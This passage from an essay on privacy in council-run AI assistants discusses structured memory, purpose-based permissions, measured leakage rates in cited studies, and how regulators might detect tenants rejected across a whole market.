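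A personal assistant like Carla's can't be divided so neatly, but its memory can. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, in *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sort a user's stored facts into domains without changing the model. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that earlier remedies gave the model one flat list and relied on it to select the relevant facts. Sorting may help with that selection, but a model that reads every section can still use them all. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that a stored fact can leave detectable traces in a message that never mentions it. Keeping a fact secret reliably therefore requires leaving it out of what the model reads for that task. But some facts belong in two sections, as when Carla falls behind with her rent because she was in hospital.

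Permissions by purpose handle this better because they depend on the task. Goel and Gurevych told agents to name the recipient and what was appropriate for them before writing anything. Across three models, leaks fell from 52% to 16% of the tasks the agents attempted, and the share of tasks they completed rose from 63% to 86%. A separate filter that deleted private items without knowing the task also reduced leaks, but completion fell to 23% because it deleted things the recipient needed. Training can also help. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model leaked about 26% of facts after 48 tasks on the CIMemories test before training, and stayed below 5% afterwards. Even 5% is a lot if the facts include someone's HIV status, so the most sensitive facts should stay out of memory unless the user asks the assistant to keep them.

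Using several suppliers would reduce any one supplier's power, but Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that it would do less to prevent shared verdicts than it seems to. Each new supplier is also another company that holds tenants' data. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have suggested a lottery among rejected applicants, which needs only one supplier. Some landlords would then let flats to people who turned out to be unable to pay, so a lottery is better suited to offering first viewings than to making final decisions.

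Every remedy that separates information can also block help. Suppose 300 children in the city have asthma and live in damp flats. The hospital knows about the asthma and the housing office knows about the damp. With complete separation, nobody finds these children until their parents complain, although their flats should be repaired first.

Walzer's theory doesn't require this, because its test is whether the fact is needed to apply the receiving sphere's own criterion. The council repairs flats according to need, and a child's asthma is part of the need for a dry bedroom. With the parents' permission, the hospital could send the housing office an address and the words "urgent damp repair", without the child's records. The council should also promise not to use the information against the family, for example by treating an undeclared adult in the flat as evidence of fraud. Otherwise some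 parents would refuse permission, and their children would stay in damp rooms.

### Rules for each use, and the limits of a model

The council can apply most of the separation by setting rules for each job it gives an assistant. These rules can specify the criterion, the records the assistant may open, who may receive its output, whose interests it should serve and whether it may decide anything. The same model could then work under strict rules in the benefit office and loose ones in the parks department.

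The council cannot buy a model that has knowledge of housing but none of health. The model learned both from the same text, and it would be worse at housing without knowledge of asthma. This general knowledge also lets the model infer information from records it isn't allowed to use. If a bank statement shows monthly payments to a cancer clinic, the model can infer the illness without opening a medical file. The council could test for this by changing the clinic's name to a gym's in some files and checking whether the model's output changes.

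General limits, such as refusing to help someone attack their landlord, belong in the model because they should hold in every job. But a change to the model affects every use. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that extra training to make a model more helpful could make it worse at judging what to reveal. For example, it might mention a family's inheritance dispute in a visa application. A supplier that improves its model for sales staff may therefore make it less discreet in the housing office. The council should test every use after each update, even when the supplier made the update for someone else.

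Nobody can find shared refusals by testing one use or one model. Each of the five landlords could check his own software carefully and see only an ordinary rejection rate. Jain and colleagues want regulators to look for people whom a whole market turns away, because regulators can demand records from every firm. A regulator would have to link each applicant's records across landlords, and perhaps across employers and lenders. That database would be very useful to anyone who wanted to score people across their whole lives, so the law should let the regulator use it to find unfair patterns but never to decide anything about a person in it.
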